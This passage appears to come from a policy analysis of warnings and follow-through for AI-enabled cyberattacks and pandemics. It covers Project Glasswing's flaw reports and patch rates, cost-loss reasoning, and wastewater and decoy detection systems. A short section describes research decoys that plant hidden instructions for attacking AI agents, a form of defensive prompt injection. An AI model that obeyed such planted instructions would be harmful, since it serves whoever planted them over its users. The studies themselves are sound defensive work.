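Other scholars put more of the responsibility on the people who give warnings. Meyer, Otto and colleagues (2010), in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*, treat the gap between warning and response as a problem of persuasion. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue that earlier work put too much weight on political will and took the quality of warnings for granted. They distinguish signs of trouble from warnings. A chart of rising AI test scores, for example, becomes a warning only when someone tells a particular utility what could happen and what to do. In later work, Meyer, De Franco and Otto ask when warnings lead policymakers to pay attention, change their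 minds and mobilize. PeaceLab's *Warning about conflicts and pandemics* (2020) applies the same reasoning to COVID-19, after critics accused leaders in the US and UK of recklessly ignoring warnings.

The two views support different spending choices. If Betts is right, better-written warnings will help only a little, because the obstacle is in the minds of their readers. If Meyer's group is right, an agency could get more protection from its existing intelligence by presenting it better. Both views rely largely on cases that ended in disaster. Scholars have less reason to study warnings that leaders ignored without consequence, so these cases can't show how often ignoring a warning is a mistake.

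### Why most justified alarms are followed by nothing

Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and every year he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he supposedly said, referring to the two world wars. His record is excellent if judged only by the number of correct answers.

The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to judge the value of weather warnings, accounts for the size of the mistakes. A planner who follows it protects when the probability of harm is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss that protection would prevent. If protection costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, the threshold is 5 percent. The table shows what a planner can expect from responding to 20 alarms.

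| Probability of attack at each alarm | Alarms followed by nothing, out of 20 | Spent on protection | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.6 | 100 | 40 |
| 5% | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 18 | 100 | 200 |
| 25% | 15 | 100 | 500 |

If exactly 5 percent of warnings are correct, the planner breaks even by responding to all of them, even though about 19 of the 20 are false alarms. At 10 percent, responding saves twice what it costs, but 18 are still false alarms. An auditor who counted only false alarms could hardly tell these warnings from ones that are correct 2 percent of the time, which cost more to respond to than they save.

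Accurate warnings can also be followed by long quiet periods. If each alarm has a 5 percent chance of being followed by an attack, there is a better than even chance that no attack will follow any of the first 13. Few officials would keep their jobs or budgets through 59 false alarms in a row, yet a shorter run would not be strong evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. Only at 59 does the chance of such a run fall below 5 percent if the warnings are accurate.

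The threshold is higher when protection is less effective. If the same spending prevented only half the loss, the probability would have to be at least 10 percent to justify it.

False alarms can also make people less willing to believe the next warning. Betts reports that Israel's commanders rated the danger of attack higher in May 1973 than in October. No attack came in May, so David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility and could not persuade colleagues in October, when the danger was real. If each false alarm did an additional 5 in damage by weakening the response to later warnings, the threshold would rise from 5 to about 9.5 percent. An agency that cares about its influence might therefore sensibly stay silent about a 7 percent danger, although a utility that knew of it would want to act.

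Some warnings look like false alarms because they worked. An attacker who learns that the target has prepared may call off the attack, and a utility that blocks outside access to its controllers may never find out whether anyone was planning to break in. Planners can partly correct for this by counting blocked attempts as well as damage. They can also check whether events given a 5 percent chance happen about 5 percent of the time, which is a fairer test than whether most warnings come true.

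### How much time a warning gives

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner introduced the idea of the adaptation buffer, the time before a new AI capability becomes widely available. The buffer exists because the first system with a dangerous capability is usually expensive and private, but the cost of reproducing that capability then falls quickly. Toner writes that a high-end gaming chip can often run a task that required a world-class computing cluster a couple of years earlier.

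Estimates of the buffer, the time before frontier AI capabilities become widely available, have shortened. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones on benchmarks. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expected the hacking skills of restricted frontier models to become broadly available within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*.

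These figures measure different things. An open model can match a closed one on general benchmarks but still be worse at writing exploits, so the buffer for a particular attack may be longer than three months. The buffer could also shrink. In September, NSA (2026) and two other US agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, meaning they were training their own models on the American models' answers.

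The table compares the time needed for some defensive responses with buffers of 3 and 12 months. The time for installing patches comes from Halstead and Righetti's estimate for widely used software, and the average time for writing a patch comes from Project Glasswing. The last two rows are illustrative assumptions.

| Response | Time to decide, build and deploy | Done within 3 months? | Done within 12 months? |
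|---|---|---|---|
| Install an existing patch | 2 weeks to 3 months | Usually | Yes |
| Write a patch for a newly reported flaw, then install it | 1 to 3.5 months, plus any wait before work starts | Sometimes | Usually |
| Replace a water utility's outdated controllers | 2.5 years, including a year to get the money | No | No |
| Build a public health laboratory | 4 years | No | No |

Even simple responses can use up a short lead time. The credit-rating company Moody's found in October 2026 that organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

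Planners have to start slower projects before anyone demonstrates the capability. With a 12-month buffer, a utility that needs 2.5 years to replace its controllers must begin 18 months before the first demonstration. It must then rely on forecasts alone and accept more false alarms than if it waited. Planners who wait to see a working attack in effect rule out every project that takes longer than the buffer.

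Toner suggests that developers can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying the wide release of dangerous capabilities, and that researchers can help by forecasting those capabilities earlier and more clearly. Toner opposes trying to restrict them forever, because governments would have to monitor more and more people as the necessary computing power got cheaper, and would still fail. But Toner acknowledges that defenders could still have too little time. If someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, defenders would have no time to prepare.

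A buffer is also useless if nobody notices it has begun. Toner judged that the buffer had already started for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research tool was close to providing meaningful help. Yet US rules on DNA synthesis screening, an obvious defense to complete during that period, still have gaps.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to use one such buffer. The company gave about 50 partner organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to check their own software, and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Each confirmed flaw is a specific warning with an obvious response, so the project provides an unusually clear measure of how often warnings lead to action.

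By May 22, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated. By then, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent.

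Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were recent, and the company's disclosure policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. But the company also acknowledged that its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system, and some maintainers asked it to send them more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slowest patches because it covers only those finished within the first weeks.

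Organizations fixing their own code moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Business customers of Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks using a less capable public model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who makes the fixes. A company can assign its own engineers, while an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

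The gap between discovery and repair grew after May. The table combines figures for flaws of all severities from the Cloud Security Alliance and VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Known or marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 |
| September 8 | 26,153 | 202 |
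| November 2 | 37,966 | 217 |

The November figures suggest that maintainers had fixed only 0.6 percent of the findings, most of which had never reached them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers had fixed 217 and had received another 4,866 that they hadn't yet fixed. Anthropic had yet to report 193. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws they knew about.

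The true share is probably higher. VulnCheck found 442 publicly numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Projects usually publish a number when a fix is ready, and Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches. But missing records probably don't explain the whole gap. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. At that rate, maintainers would need almost 50 years to clear the 4,866 flaws waiting for them. Even if they were actually working ten times as fast, they would need about five years.

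VulnCheck also questions how useful the findings are. As far as it knows, attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 numbered flaws. This could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that maintainers patched the important ones before attackers found them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of them by early November. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and 6 were of low severity. That accuracy is far below the 94 percent Anthropic reports, although curl is only one project and experts had already examined it closely.

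In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched, that the data looked odd and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds the details because attackers could use them against anyone who hasn't installed a patch. That justifies keeping individual flaws secret, but not leaving outsiders unable to judge the results. Anthropic could publish the share of each month's reports that maintainers fixed within 90 days. This would show whether the response was improving without revealing any flaw.

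From September 17 to October 6, the OpenJS Foundation team that registers flaws in JavaScript projects paused all security operations except watching for emergencies, following a similar break by curl's developers. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software, and that the team wanted to show that taking a break was acceptable. The team had already published 146 flaws in 2026, compared with 3 in all of 2025. No emergency arose during the pause, and Gascón expects another break around the end of the year.

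Anthropic had a similar bottleneck. In October, it said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It released a tool that lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, and it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings. Both approaches get warnings out faster, but they leave the checking to maintainers, who may have even less time for it.

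When repair is the bottleneck, finding more flaws has little value unless it changes which ones people fix. Suppose a project has 100 known flaws, 10 of them dangerous, and its volunteers can fix 20 a month. If they choose at random, they will fix about 2 dangerous flaws in the first month. Another 900 reports with the same share of dangerous ones would not change that number. A reliable ranking of the original 100 would let the volunteers fix all 10 dangerous flaws that month. A second volunteer team would double the number of fixes of every kind. Funders should therefore pay for ranking and repair before paying for more scans. Anthropic has started to support this work through a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security program that helps maintainers process reports.

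### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, 2026, six leaders of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies jointly urged businesses to prepare for attacks using frontier AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked executives to disconnect systems that don't need outside access, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in.

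Executives could hardly have missed this warning, and its source was credible. But the agencies gave no probabilities, set no deadlines and offered no money, and they said themselves that the recommended actions were not new. A company that had postponed replacing its old equipment for ten years learned that the work was now more urgent, but not how much more urgent. It couldn't use the cost-loss rule without supplying its own estimate of the risk. The agencies also addressed leaders in every industry at once, which makes it easier for each to assume that the most important work belongs to someone else.

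There is a reasonable case for such a general warning. The recommended measures harden systems broadly, so companies can benefit from them even if the agencies were wrong about the timing. More detail might also have revealed secret sources or given attackers ideas.

After the June statement, the White House launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in July, a member of Congress proposed $100 million for infrastructure operators in September, and the FBI began its Countershift campaign at the end of November. These steps offered the practical help that the statement lacked, but there is no evidence that the statement caused any of them. The congressional proposal, for example, followed attacks on water facilities.

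Companies' reactions are harder to judge. *AI cyberattacks outpace Australian firms' defences* (Cueto, 2026) reported in September that three Australian regulators had moved that year to make boards formally accountable for cybersecurity. In a survey there, 57 percent of IT professionals expected a chief executive to resign or lose the job after a major breach. That gives executives a personal reason to act, though fear of blame could also lead them to buy visible measures rather than useful ones. In November, *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* (Shepherd, 2026) covered a report that organizations were struggling to keep skilled security staff. The description of boards as "idealistic but passive" suggests that many of them accept the warning in principle but do little about it.

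Neither article measures what companies did before and after June, so the effect of the warning is unknown. The agencies could measure it fairly cheaply by using internet scans to count the industrial controllers that outsiders can reach and the servers that still run software with known flaws. If those numbers fell no faster after the warning than before it, the agencies should try something other than issuing another statement.

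### What follow-through does to a forecast's value

Follow-through is the probability that people complete, in time, the response a warning requires. In the three-threat example, the 70 percent forecasts were worth 7.8 because the official always acted on them, while extra hardening at the same price was worth 4.

Suppose the state keeps its broad hardening in place until a tailored defense is ready, so a failed response to a forecast leaves it no worse off than having no forecast. The forecasts are then worth 7.8 multiplied by the follow-through. This is less than their cost of 5 when follow-through is below 64 percent, and less than the extra hardening is worth when follow-through is below about 51 percent.

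A few ordinary problems are enough to make follow-through that low. If there is a 95 percent chance that the right official reads the forecast, and then an 80 percent chance at each step that the official believes it, finds the money and finishes the defense in time, the chance of follow-through is 49 percent. The official should therefore buy the extra hardening, even though each step will probably succeed.

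A failed response does more damage if the state has to give up its hardening to pay for the tailored defense, because a delay could then leave it with no defense and a loss of 100. In the last column of the table, the official is assumed to know the odds and to stop acting on forecasts when acting on them would increase the expected loss.

| Follow-through | Value of the forecasts if hardening stays in place | Value of the forecasts if a failed response leaves no defense |
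|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 95% | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 3.95 |
| 80% | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 0 |

In this second case, the forecasts beat the extra hardening only if follow-through is above 90 percent, and they are worthless if it is below about 76 percent. At 70 percent, an official who ignored the possibility of failure and acted on every forecast of A or B would raise the expected loss from 50 to about 56. Agencies should therefore keep an old defense running until its replacement works, even if running both for a time costs more.

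Hardening may not get done either. If the extra hardening has an 80 percent chance of completion, it is worth 3.2, and the forecasts need only a 41 percent chance of being acted on to match it. Planners should apply the same skepticism to both purchases, especially when the hardening depends on the same overworked staff.

When follow-through is poor, more accurate forecasts can help more than one might expect. At a follow-through of 49 percent, forecasts that are right 80 percent of the time are worth 6.8, compared with 3.8 for forecasts that are right 70 percent of the time. To get the same improvement with the 70 percent forecasts, an official would have to raise follow-through to about 87 percent. Which is easier depends on why warnings aren't acted on. If a utility has nobody available to install a patch, better accuracy won't help, but reserving a week of an engineer's time might.

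### Agreeing on the response in advance

Organizations can improve follow-through with if-then commitments, deciding before any warning arrives what they will do if a specified event occurs. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky described how AI developers could use such commitments. For example, a company might promise that if its model can help a novice build a weapon capable of mass casualties, it will not release the model without safeguards that prevent this. Similarly, a state could require its water utilities to patch or disconnect a controller within 72 hours after CISA lists a flaw in it.

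Such a rule settles much of the argument while people are calm, before anyone has to admit that an earlier decision was wrong. It also identifies who must act, so no one can assume that someone else will. In the three-threat example, under a good rule the official would build the tailored defense after a forecast of A or B and do nothing new after a forecast of C, however alarming it seems.

A plan to act on a warning can fail because its trigger is badly chosen. If the trigger requires certainty, the response comes too late, and if it is vague, people can argue about whether it has been met. AI developers face this problem when their tests neither demonstrate a dangerous capability nor rule it out. Planners can use the cost-loss rule to choose a probability at which to act, and should also specify who estimates it. They need a way to cancel the response if the evidence changes, but if canceling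 is too easy, the commitment does little to ensure action. Betts was pessimistic about organizational reforms in general, partly because institutions let them decay as memories of the last disaster fade. Regular drills would at least show whether a commitment still works.

Reserving money in advance removes another cause of delay. In July 2020, a forecast of severe flooding in Bangladesh triggered the release of $5.2 million from a United Nations emergency fund under a plan agencies had already agreed on. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that households that received cash before the flood peaked were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating. However, forecasters of AI-enabled attacks lack the long records that flood forecasters can use to set a trigger.

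A reserve can still pay out too late if its trigger is badly chosen. The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2017 to get money quickly to poor countries during outbreaks. Its rules required, among other conditions, that 12 weeks pass from the start of an outbreak before the facility could pay out. It released about $196 million for COVID-19 at the end of April 2020, roughly three months after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency.

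In the three-threat example, if reserving money and agreeing on triggers raised follow-through from 49 to 80 percent, the value of the 70 percent forecasts would rise by about 2.4. The official should pay up to that amount for the arrangement, including the cost of keeping the money idle in years when it isn't needed.

Betts found that other popular remedies create new problems. An agency that always plans for the worst case will raise so many alarms that people stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to challenge every assessment, colleagues may treat the objections as a formality. Neither remedy would have given open-source maintainers more time to write patches. Before choosing a remedy, planners should trace how a few recent warnings were handled and find the step where the response to each one stopped.

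## Which early-detection systems both inform planners and defend directly?

Early-detection infrastructure consists of standing systems that detect an attack, outbreak or incident soon after it begins. These systems can limit the damage, and planners can also use the data to spend better later. The first benefit doesn't require any change in budgets, so a detection system can be worth buying even when a forecast is not.

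### Direct value and planning value

Suppose the official in the three-threat example can spend 5 on a system that detects any of the three threats soon after it arrives, and that responding early cuts the loss by 12 percent. With broad hardening in place, the expected loss falls from 50 to 44, a saving of 6. Suppose also that the system's data predict the coming threat as accurately as the 50 percent forecasters do. Those predictions add another 1.1 if the official can still move money between defenses.

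| Purchase, each costing 5 | Value if the budget can change | Value if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that are right 50% of the time | 1.25 | 0 |
| Forecasts that are right 70% of the time | 7.8 | 0 |
| More broad hardening | 4 | 4 |
| Detection system | 7.1 | 6 |

The detection system still depends on responders acting on its alarms, but nobody has to persuade a legislature to pay for a new defense. If responders act in time on only two-thirds of alarms, the direct saving falls to 4, which is less than the system costs.

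A system that detects only one threat has to work much better. Under broad hardening, threat C accounts for 10 of the expected loss of 50, so a detector for C alone would have to prevent 60 percent of C's damage to save 6.

Some searches for weaknesses also defend directly, as Project Glasswing does when the people who find a software flaw can fix it themselves.

### From a sewage sample to an alarm

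Most public health laboratories test sewage with PCR, which copies and counts a chosen stretch of genetic material. PCR is fast and sensitive, but the laboratory has to decide in advance which pathogens to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads short fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody expected.

The largest public collection of such data from sewage comes from CASPER, a network of US laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites that serve 13 million people across nine states. One of the partners is the nonprofit SecureBio, whose detection group was called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until early 2026.

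Partners collect sewage, usually every week. The laboratory prepares each sample to favor viruses, and a sequencing machine reads about a billion pairs of fragments from it. Software then compares the fragments with known genomes and raises an alert if it finds a pathogen of concern. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, the software also looks for fragments with signs of genetic engineering. When it flags one, another program pieces together the surrounding sequence from other fragments. The group has used this method to find an engineered virus in sewage. The virus turned out to be harmless and came from vaccine research near a monitored site.

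Experts used to review every flagged fragment. AI models now handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the human workload by about 80 percent, SecureBio (2026) reported in March. If a detection looks real, the team notifies local health officials. The fastest case so far took seven days, from a sample collected on March 9, 2026 to a measles warning on March 16. The group thinks it can reduce this to five days, and to three with much more funding.

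CASPER once detected measles in an area of more than a million people with a single known case. The network had detected measles 21 times by March, but nobody has counted the cases it missed, so its sensitivity to measles is unknown.

### What sensitivity costs

Viruses are hard to detect in sewage mainly because very little of the genetic material there comes from human viruses. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues compared earlier sequencing studies with local infection rates in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*. In a week when 1 percent of people caught COVID-19, about 240 of every billion fragments sequenced would come from the virus in the most sensitive of these studies, and fewer than one in the least sensitive. The researchers suspect that differences in sewers and laboratory methods explain much of the gap.

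They then estimated how much it would cost per year at a single site to detect a virus that enters sewage the way the COVID-19 virus does. They counted a virus as detected once 100 of its fragments had appeared. The last column adds a capture panel, a set of probes that pull out fragments of about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing.

| Study the estimate uses | Detection before 1% have been infected | Detection before 0.01% | Detection before 0.01%, with capture panel |
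|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph (California) | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 |
| Rothman (California) | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $287,000 |
| Spurbeck (Ohio) | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion | Not tested |

At these prices, a 20-site network that detected a new virus before 0.01 percent of people had been infected would cost roughly $40 million to $160 million a year with either California method. A panel makes detection more than 20 times cheaper, but only for viruses on its list, and it may make unexpected viruses harder to find. *Testing wastewater for public health*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore proposes running targeted and untargeted sequencing side by side.

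Other samples contain less unrelated material. McLaren (2026) explains in *New preprint* that human viruses made up a much larger share of airplane sewage than of city sewage in early tests, and that airplane sewage comes from the long-distance travelers who can spread a pathogen fastest. SecureBio also sequences pooled nasal swabs in Boston, where it had collected more than 16,000 by March.

### National programs

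The US National Wastewater Surveillance System covers far more people than CASPER but tests only for listed pathogens. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system had 1,871 sites serving about 45 percent of the population in 2024. It could accept data on 31 targets, though most sites tested for only a few. The median time from collecting a sample to reporting the result was seven days, of which testing took only two or three. Health departments could therefore speed up warnings considerably by sending in results sooner, and most still upload data by hand.

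The system can quickly start testing for a known threat. When bird flu spread among dairy cattle in 2024, the number of sites testing for that type of influenza rose from 25 to 551 within the year.

The think tank IFP estimates that a national metagenomic program would cost up to $100 million a year. That includes $44 million for swabbing travelers at 20 airports, which IFP estimates would reveal a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015 percent of air travelers had caught it. Another $10 million would pay for testing airplane sewage at six airports, which IFP estimates would detect the pathogen before 0.04 percent had caught it. These figures come partly from simulations, and no program of this size has tested them.

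The US government has proposed a similar system called Biothreat Radar. In September 2025, the health secretary praised the program in print, but sources inside and outside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said it didn't appear to exist yet, according to NOTUS's *RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn’t Appear to Exist*. The CDC budget request for fiscal year 2027 supports developing and deploying it, including metagenomic monitoring at ports of entry.

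### What a few days are worth

If cases double every seven days, detecting an outbreak 14 days earlier means a quarter as many people are infected when the response starts: 2,000 instead of 8,000, for example. The table shows how this reduction depends on how fast the outbreak grows.

| Time gained | Cases double every 3.5 days | Every 7 days | Every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 45% | 67% | 82% |
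| 5 days | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| 14 days | 6% | 25% | 50% |

*Infections when the response starts, as a share of what they would have been without the time gained.*

If cases double weekly, cutting CASPER's best time from seven days to three would mean about a third fewer people are infected when the response starts. Total harm would fall by less, and if the response doesn't slow the disease, the epidemic would still infect about as many people in the end.

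*The value of environmental surveillance for pandemic response* models the effect of such surveillance in a pandemic like COVID-19. A warning five days earlier than doctors' reports of symptoms would reduce first-year deaths from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people, about a tenth. The paper estimates a net benefit of $1,450 per person (range $609 to $2,740), but this benefit depends heavily on how well the public health response works.

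Five days may be optimistic for such a disease. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* estimates that early-detection systems would have caught COVID-19 only about three days (0.4 weeks) sooner, but HIV 110 weeks sooner, because people can carry and spread HIV for years before they become ill. These systems are therefore most useful against pathogens that spread widely before hospitals notice anything unusual.

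If a human-caused outbreak that does $1 trillion in damage has a 0.3 percent annual chance (forecasters' median estimate before the Active Site trial), the expected loss is roughly $3 billion a year. A detection system that averts a tenth of the damage is then worth about $300 million a year. IFP's $100 million program would break even if it averted about 3.3 percent. With another $120 million for the existing national system, the minimum that health groups have requested from Congress, the two together would need to avert about 7.3 percent.

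The calculation leaves out natural outbreaks, which the same systems would detect, so it understates the systems' value. But a planner who shares the most skeptical forecasters' estimate of 0.005 percent should value the protection against human-caused outbreaks at only $5 million a year, and would have to justify the program by its benefits against natural disease.

### Digital alarms

Defenders against AI-enabled cyberattacks and other misuse have similar systems, but evidence that these reduce harm is scarcer.

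| System | What it detects | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Intruders who probe machines that no legitimate user needs | The network's owner, or a security firm that runs many decoys |
| AI incident reports and databases | Harm or near misses involving AI, after they happen | Regulators, or anyone who reads a public database |
| Information-sharing centers | Attacks that one member has seen and others may face next | Member organizations |

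Decoys on the open internet mainly produce information. For "LLM Agent Honeypot" (2025), Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research set up deliberately weak servers with hidden instructions that a person or simple script would ignore but a language model might follow. They also timed the replies, since AI models respond faster than people. They found 8 attacks that probably came from AI agents among about 8 million attempts over three months. That count is out of date because attackers have since adopted AI widely. But such decoys can still reveal attackers who run models on their own computers, which AI companies' misuse reports can't do.

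Decoys inside a network also protect it directly. Suppose a utility hides 10 decoys among 100 real machines. An intruder who probes 20 machines at random has an 88 percent chance of touching a decoy and triggering an alert, and the utility can cut off access before the intruder reaches the pumps. This protection depends on someone watching for the alert or on software that blocks the intruder automatically.

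Two experiments suggest that decoys also slow attackers. In a 2021 study by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, more than 130 professional security testers attacked a practice network. Decoys hindered the testers most when the researchers had told them the network might contain some. In "Hacking Back the AI-Hacker" (2024), Dario Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that feed misleading instructions to an attacking AI model. These worked in more than 95 percent of tests, but newer models may be better at ignoring such instructions. Neither experiment measured losses at real organizations.

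Incident reporting is useful mainly for planning. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news coverage, so it omits most near misses and any incidents that victims keep quiet. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report that arrives after 15 days can inform next year's budget but is too late to stop an attack that spreads within hours. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends both incident reporting and early-warning systems for dangerous AI capabilities. There is little evidence yet on whether AI incident reports have prevented later harm.

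Information-sharing centers can protect members directly if their warnings arrive before the attack does. Suppose an attacker hits ten utilities, one a day, and does $1 million in damage to each. If a center warns the others after the third attack, and the warning gives each of the remaining seven a 50% chance of blocking the attacker, it prevents $3.5 million in damage on average. If the attacker uses AI to hit all ten within an hour, the warning comes too late to prevent damage, though members may still learn what to fix.

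Many industries already have centers for sharing threat information, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI threats. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Centers usually report how many alerts they send, which doesn't show how much damage the alerts prevent.

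The benefit of warning organizations is easier to show when intruders have already entered their networks. Criminals often wait hours or days after breaking in before they encrypt a victim's files. CISA uses that time to warn victims, and it sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. A planner could estimate the warnings' value by comparing how often warned and unwarned organizations lose their files.

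### Alarms without responders

The most serious objection to detection systems is that an alarm is useless if nobody can respond. In *Wastewater Surveillance for Infectious Diseases*, Ibitoye, Semancik and colleagues found little documentation of wastewater data leading directly to public health action, and some officials still doubt its practical value. Wastewater also can't show whether a new virus makes people seriously ill, so officials may wait for hospital reports before taking disruptive measures.

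New Mexico, Oregon, Colorado and South Carolina have relied on wastewater testing to help curb measles outbreaks, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). A warning gives a health department time to send staff and start vaccinating. For a new pathogen, sequencing also provides part of the genome, which laboratories can use to start designing a test or vaccine.

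The objection is a good reason to buy detection and response together. If officials responded in time to only half of real alarms, the $300 million benefit would fall to $150 million, which is still more than IFP's program would cost. If they responded in time to less than a third, the program would no longer pay for itself, and planners should spend the next dollar on responders.

### False alarms

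Almost every alarm about a rare catastrophe will be false. If a national program sequences 10,000 samples a year and one in 1,000 sets off a false alarm, it will have 10 false alarms a year. If the yearly risk of a real outbreak is 0.3 percent, an alarm would have only about a 0.03 percent chance of being real.

A sensible program would follow each alarm with a cheap check. The table assumes that each check wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms, never misses a real outbreak, and errs independently of the earlier tests.

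| Stage | False alarms remaining | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 10 a year | 0.03% |
| After testing a fresh sample | 1 every 10 years | 3% |
| After testing patients or travelers nearby | 1 every 1,000 years | 75% |

Even the first alarm justifies another sewage test, because a 0.03 percent chance of averting $100 billion in damage (a tenth of a $1 trillion outbreak) is worth $30 million, far more than the test costs. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* recommends this kind of tiered system, in which broad monitoring triggers more targeted tests. It also points out that planners can learn where a pathogen is spreading even from signals too weak to justify an immediate response.

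Some alarms will correctly detect something harmless, like the engineered virus from vaccine research. In another case, CASPER found an unusual mumps virus downstream from an international airport. It exactly matched a vaccine strain that the US doesn't use, so it probably came from someone vaccinated shortly before flying in. A two-day follow-up test uses up two of the days that early detection gained, so laboratories should prepare these tests in advance.

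Decoys inside a network raise fewer false alarms because legitimate users have no reason to open them. Automated scans constantly hit decoys on the public internet, so a single contact there means very little.

### Attackers who avoid the sensors

CASPER's sites serve only about 4 percent of Americans, so an outbreak from a deliberate release would probably start outside the monitored area. A contagious disease would eventually reach monitored cities and airports, but the network would detect it later than its sensitivity figures suggest, because those count only infections within the monitored area. Sewage monitoring offers little protection against an agent that doesn't spread from person to person.

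Some viruses are also hard to find in sewage. Grimm and colleagues found little or no influenza in the untargeted data they studied, though CASPER, which sequences more deeply, can track influenza A trends. Programs that combine sewage, airplane waste and nasal swabs are harder to evade than programs that use only one of them.

Intruders may likewise learn to recognize decoys. If the intruder in the utility example could spot and avoid 8 of the 10, the chance of touching a decoy would fall from 88 to 36 percent. But checking every machine takes time, and Ferguson-Walter's experiment suggests that suspicion alone slows attackers. A utility can therefore benefit from announcing that it has decoys, as long as it doesn't say which machines they are.

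### Privacy

*Sequencing the wastewater virome* notes that sewage from a large city provides anonymous information about the whole population. A sample from one hospital or prison could reveal more, especially because metagenomic sequencing also reads human DNA. IFP proposes federal guidance on removing human genetic material before laboratories publish their data. Programs can also set a minimum population for each sampling site and bar the police from using the samples.

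Testing individuals requires stronger protections. The CDC's airport program collects samples anonymously from volunteers and had more than a million participants by January (CDC, 2026). That suggests a large program can work without mandatory testing, though volunteers may differ from other travelers.

Companies similarly worry that incident reports could expose customers' data or invite lawsuits. Sharing centers can remove names and pass on only the technical details that other members need. This makes the reports less useful to researchers, but a utility can block an attacker's address without knowing who the first victim was.

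### Funding between crises

Detection systems protect people only while they are running, and governments tend to fund them after a disaster and neglect them later. The US spent more than $500 million in COVID-19 relief money on its wastewater testing system between 2021 and 2024. By May 2026, the system was running on what was left of that money, and Congress had never given it dedicated funding. The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) reported in June that a House subcommittee had recognized the request for a permanent budget line, but supporters still had to get the money into the final budget.

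Digital systems have the same problem. The center that shares cyber threat information with US state and local governments lost its federal funding at the end of September 2025 and began charging for membership. The fees are hardest on the small governments that most need its help.

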